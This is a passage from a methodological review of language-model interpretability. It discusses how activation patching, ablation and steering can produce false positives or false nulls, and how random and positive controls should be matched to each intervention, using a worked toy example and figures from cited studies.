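| Llama-3.1-8B | Passed narrowly | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Failed | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |

The null result for Llama is more informative than the one for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The interval for the smaller model includes a reduction as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B, so the experiment can't rule out an equal effect. The interval for Llama excludes any reduction of more than 2 points, so Llama is a real, if limited, case of a readable direction without much influence on the behaviour. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that probe quality predicts whether the direction is causal, but three models are too few to establish that, particularly when one of the estimates is so uncertain. Earlier work on language models' refusals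 found that removing a single direction can have much larger effects.

### Effects that the feature did not cause

Experiments can also find an effect where the feature has no role. Jiang cites Makelov and colleagues (2024), who showed that patching a subspace of an activation can change the output as if the feature had changed, even though the intervention worked through a dormant pathway.

A two-coordinate example shows how. The first coordinate holds a property $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, but no later layer reads it. The second coordinate is always 0 on real inputs, although the output would respond to it if it changed. The stream is therefore $(y, 0)$. Now a researcher patches along the direction $u = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, from a run with $y = +1$ into a run with $y = -1$:

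$$(-1, 0) + \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)u = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The second coordinate is now 1, so the output changes. The network never uses $y$, even though a probe can read $y$ along $u$ and patching $u$ moves the output, which together look like good evidence that it does. The second coordinate varies only under the intervention, so the patch creates a combination of coordinates that never occurs in real runs, although the patched value along $u$ does.

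Ablating $u$ would also be misleading, because it turns $(-1, 0)$ into $(-0.5, 0.5)$. The researcher could expose the mistake by copying the whole activation, which gives $(1, 0)$ and leaves the output unchanged, or by patching each coordinate separately. This error is especially dangerous for persistent features. The first coordinate could carry $y$ from the first layer to the last without any layer reading it, and an intervention on $u$ at any layer before the output would still seem to confirm that it matters.

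Steering can have a similar effect by pushing a direction beyond its usual values. *Many Are My Names* added or subtracted twice each feature's highest recorded strength to make changes in the text easy to judge. It kept a feature for analysis only if a language model judge found a consistent effect in at least 10 of 12 responses, for at least two of six kinds of test.

When the study put 50 random directions per layer through the same procedure, 72% passed at layer 9, 60% at layer 17 and 40% at layer 22, so passing was very weak evidence of a special role. Even if every causal feature passed, the likelihood ratio at layer 9 would be only $1/0.72$, or about 1.4. The kind of effect was more informative than whether there was one. Most of the random directions that passed had effects too inconsistent to classify, compared with about a quarter of the selected features. None of these random directions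 made a character behave like an AI assistant, but some of the selected features did.

### What a control should match

The right random control depends on the intervention. For steering, a random vector of the same length added at the same layer is a reasonable comparison. For ablation, a random direction is the lenient control mentioned earlier. In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 8,192 dimensions, the stream's component along a random direction is typically about 1.1% of the stream's length, so ablation removes a vector about 0.13 long from a stream of length 12.

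A stricter control removes as much along random directions as along the real one. In Chameleon-7B, researchers scaled up the removals along 20 random directions until each token's vector lost as much length as it did when they removed the real direction. Across layers 0 to 7, removing the real direction reduced performance on the route task by 15.2 points more than on the Boolean task. For the random directions, the average difference was −1.9 points, and none of the 20 produced a difference as large as the real direction did. Jiang used random directions with nearly the same variance as the probe's direction, and removing them lowered the networks' accuracy by at most 0.004.

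With larger subspaces, the control can itself damage the model. On the bracket task, removing 256 random dimensions from Pythia-160M reduced its accuracy by 0.418, because they made up a third of the stream. Removing the same number had almost no effect on parity, so the researcher has to run the control on each task. The replacement value also matters, because setting a direction to zero can create an effect that setting it to its average would not, as happened with massive activations.

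Random controls guard mainly against false positives. To guard against false nulls, researchers need a positive control, which applies the same intervention to a feature the model is known to use. Aamir and Bin Adil had a positive control for their probe, which detected perfectly whether the user had objected at all. This showed that their method could find a direction, but not that removing one would change the model's behaviour. The success in Qwen2.5-7B partly addresses this, but a positive control in Llama would be stronger evidence about the null result there. A direction with a gain near 1 would also make a null result more plausible. Even with both, researchers would still need to check that the intervention had removed the feature.
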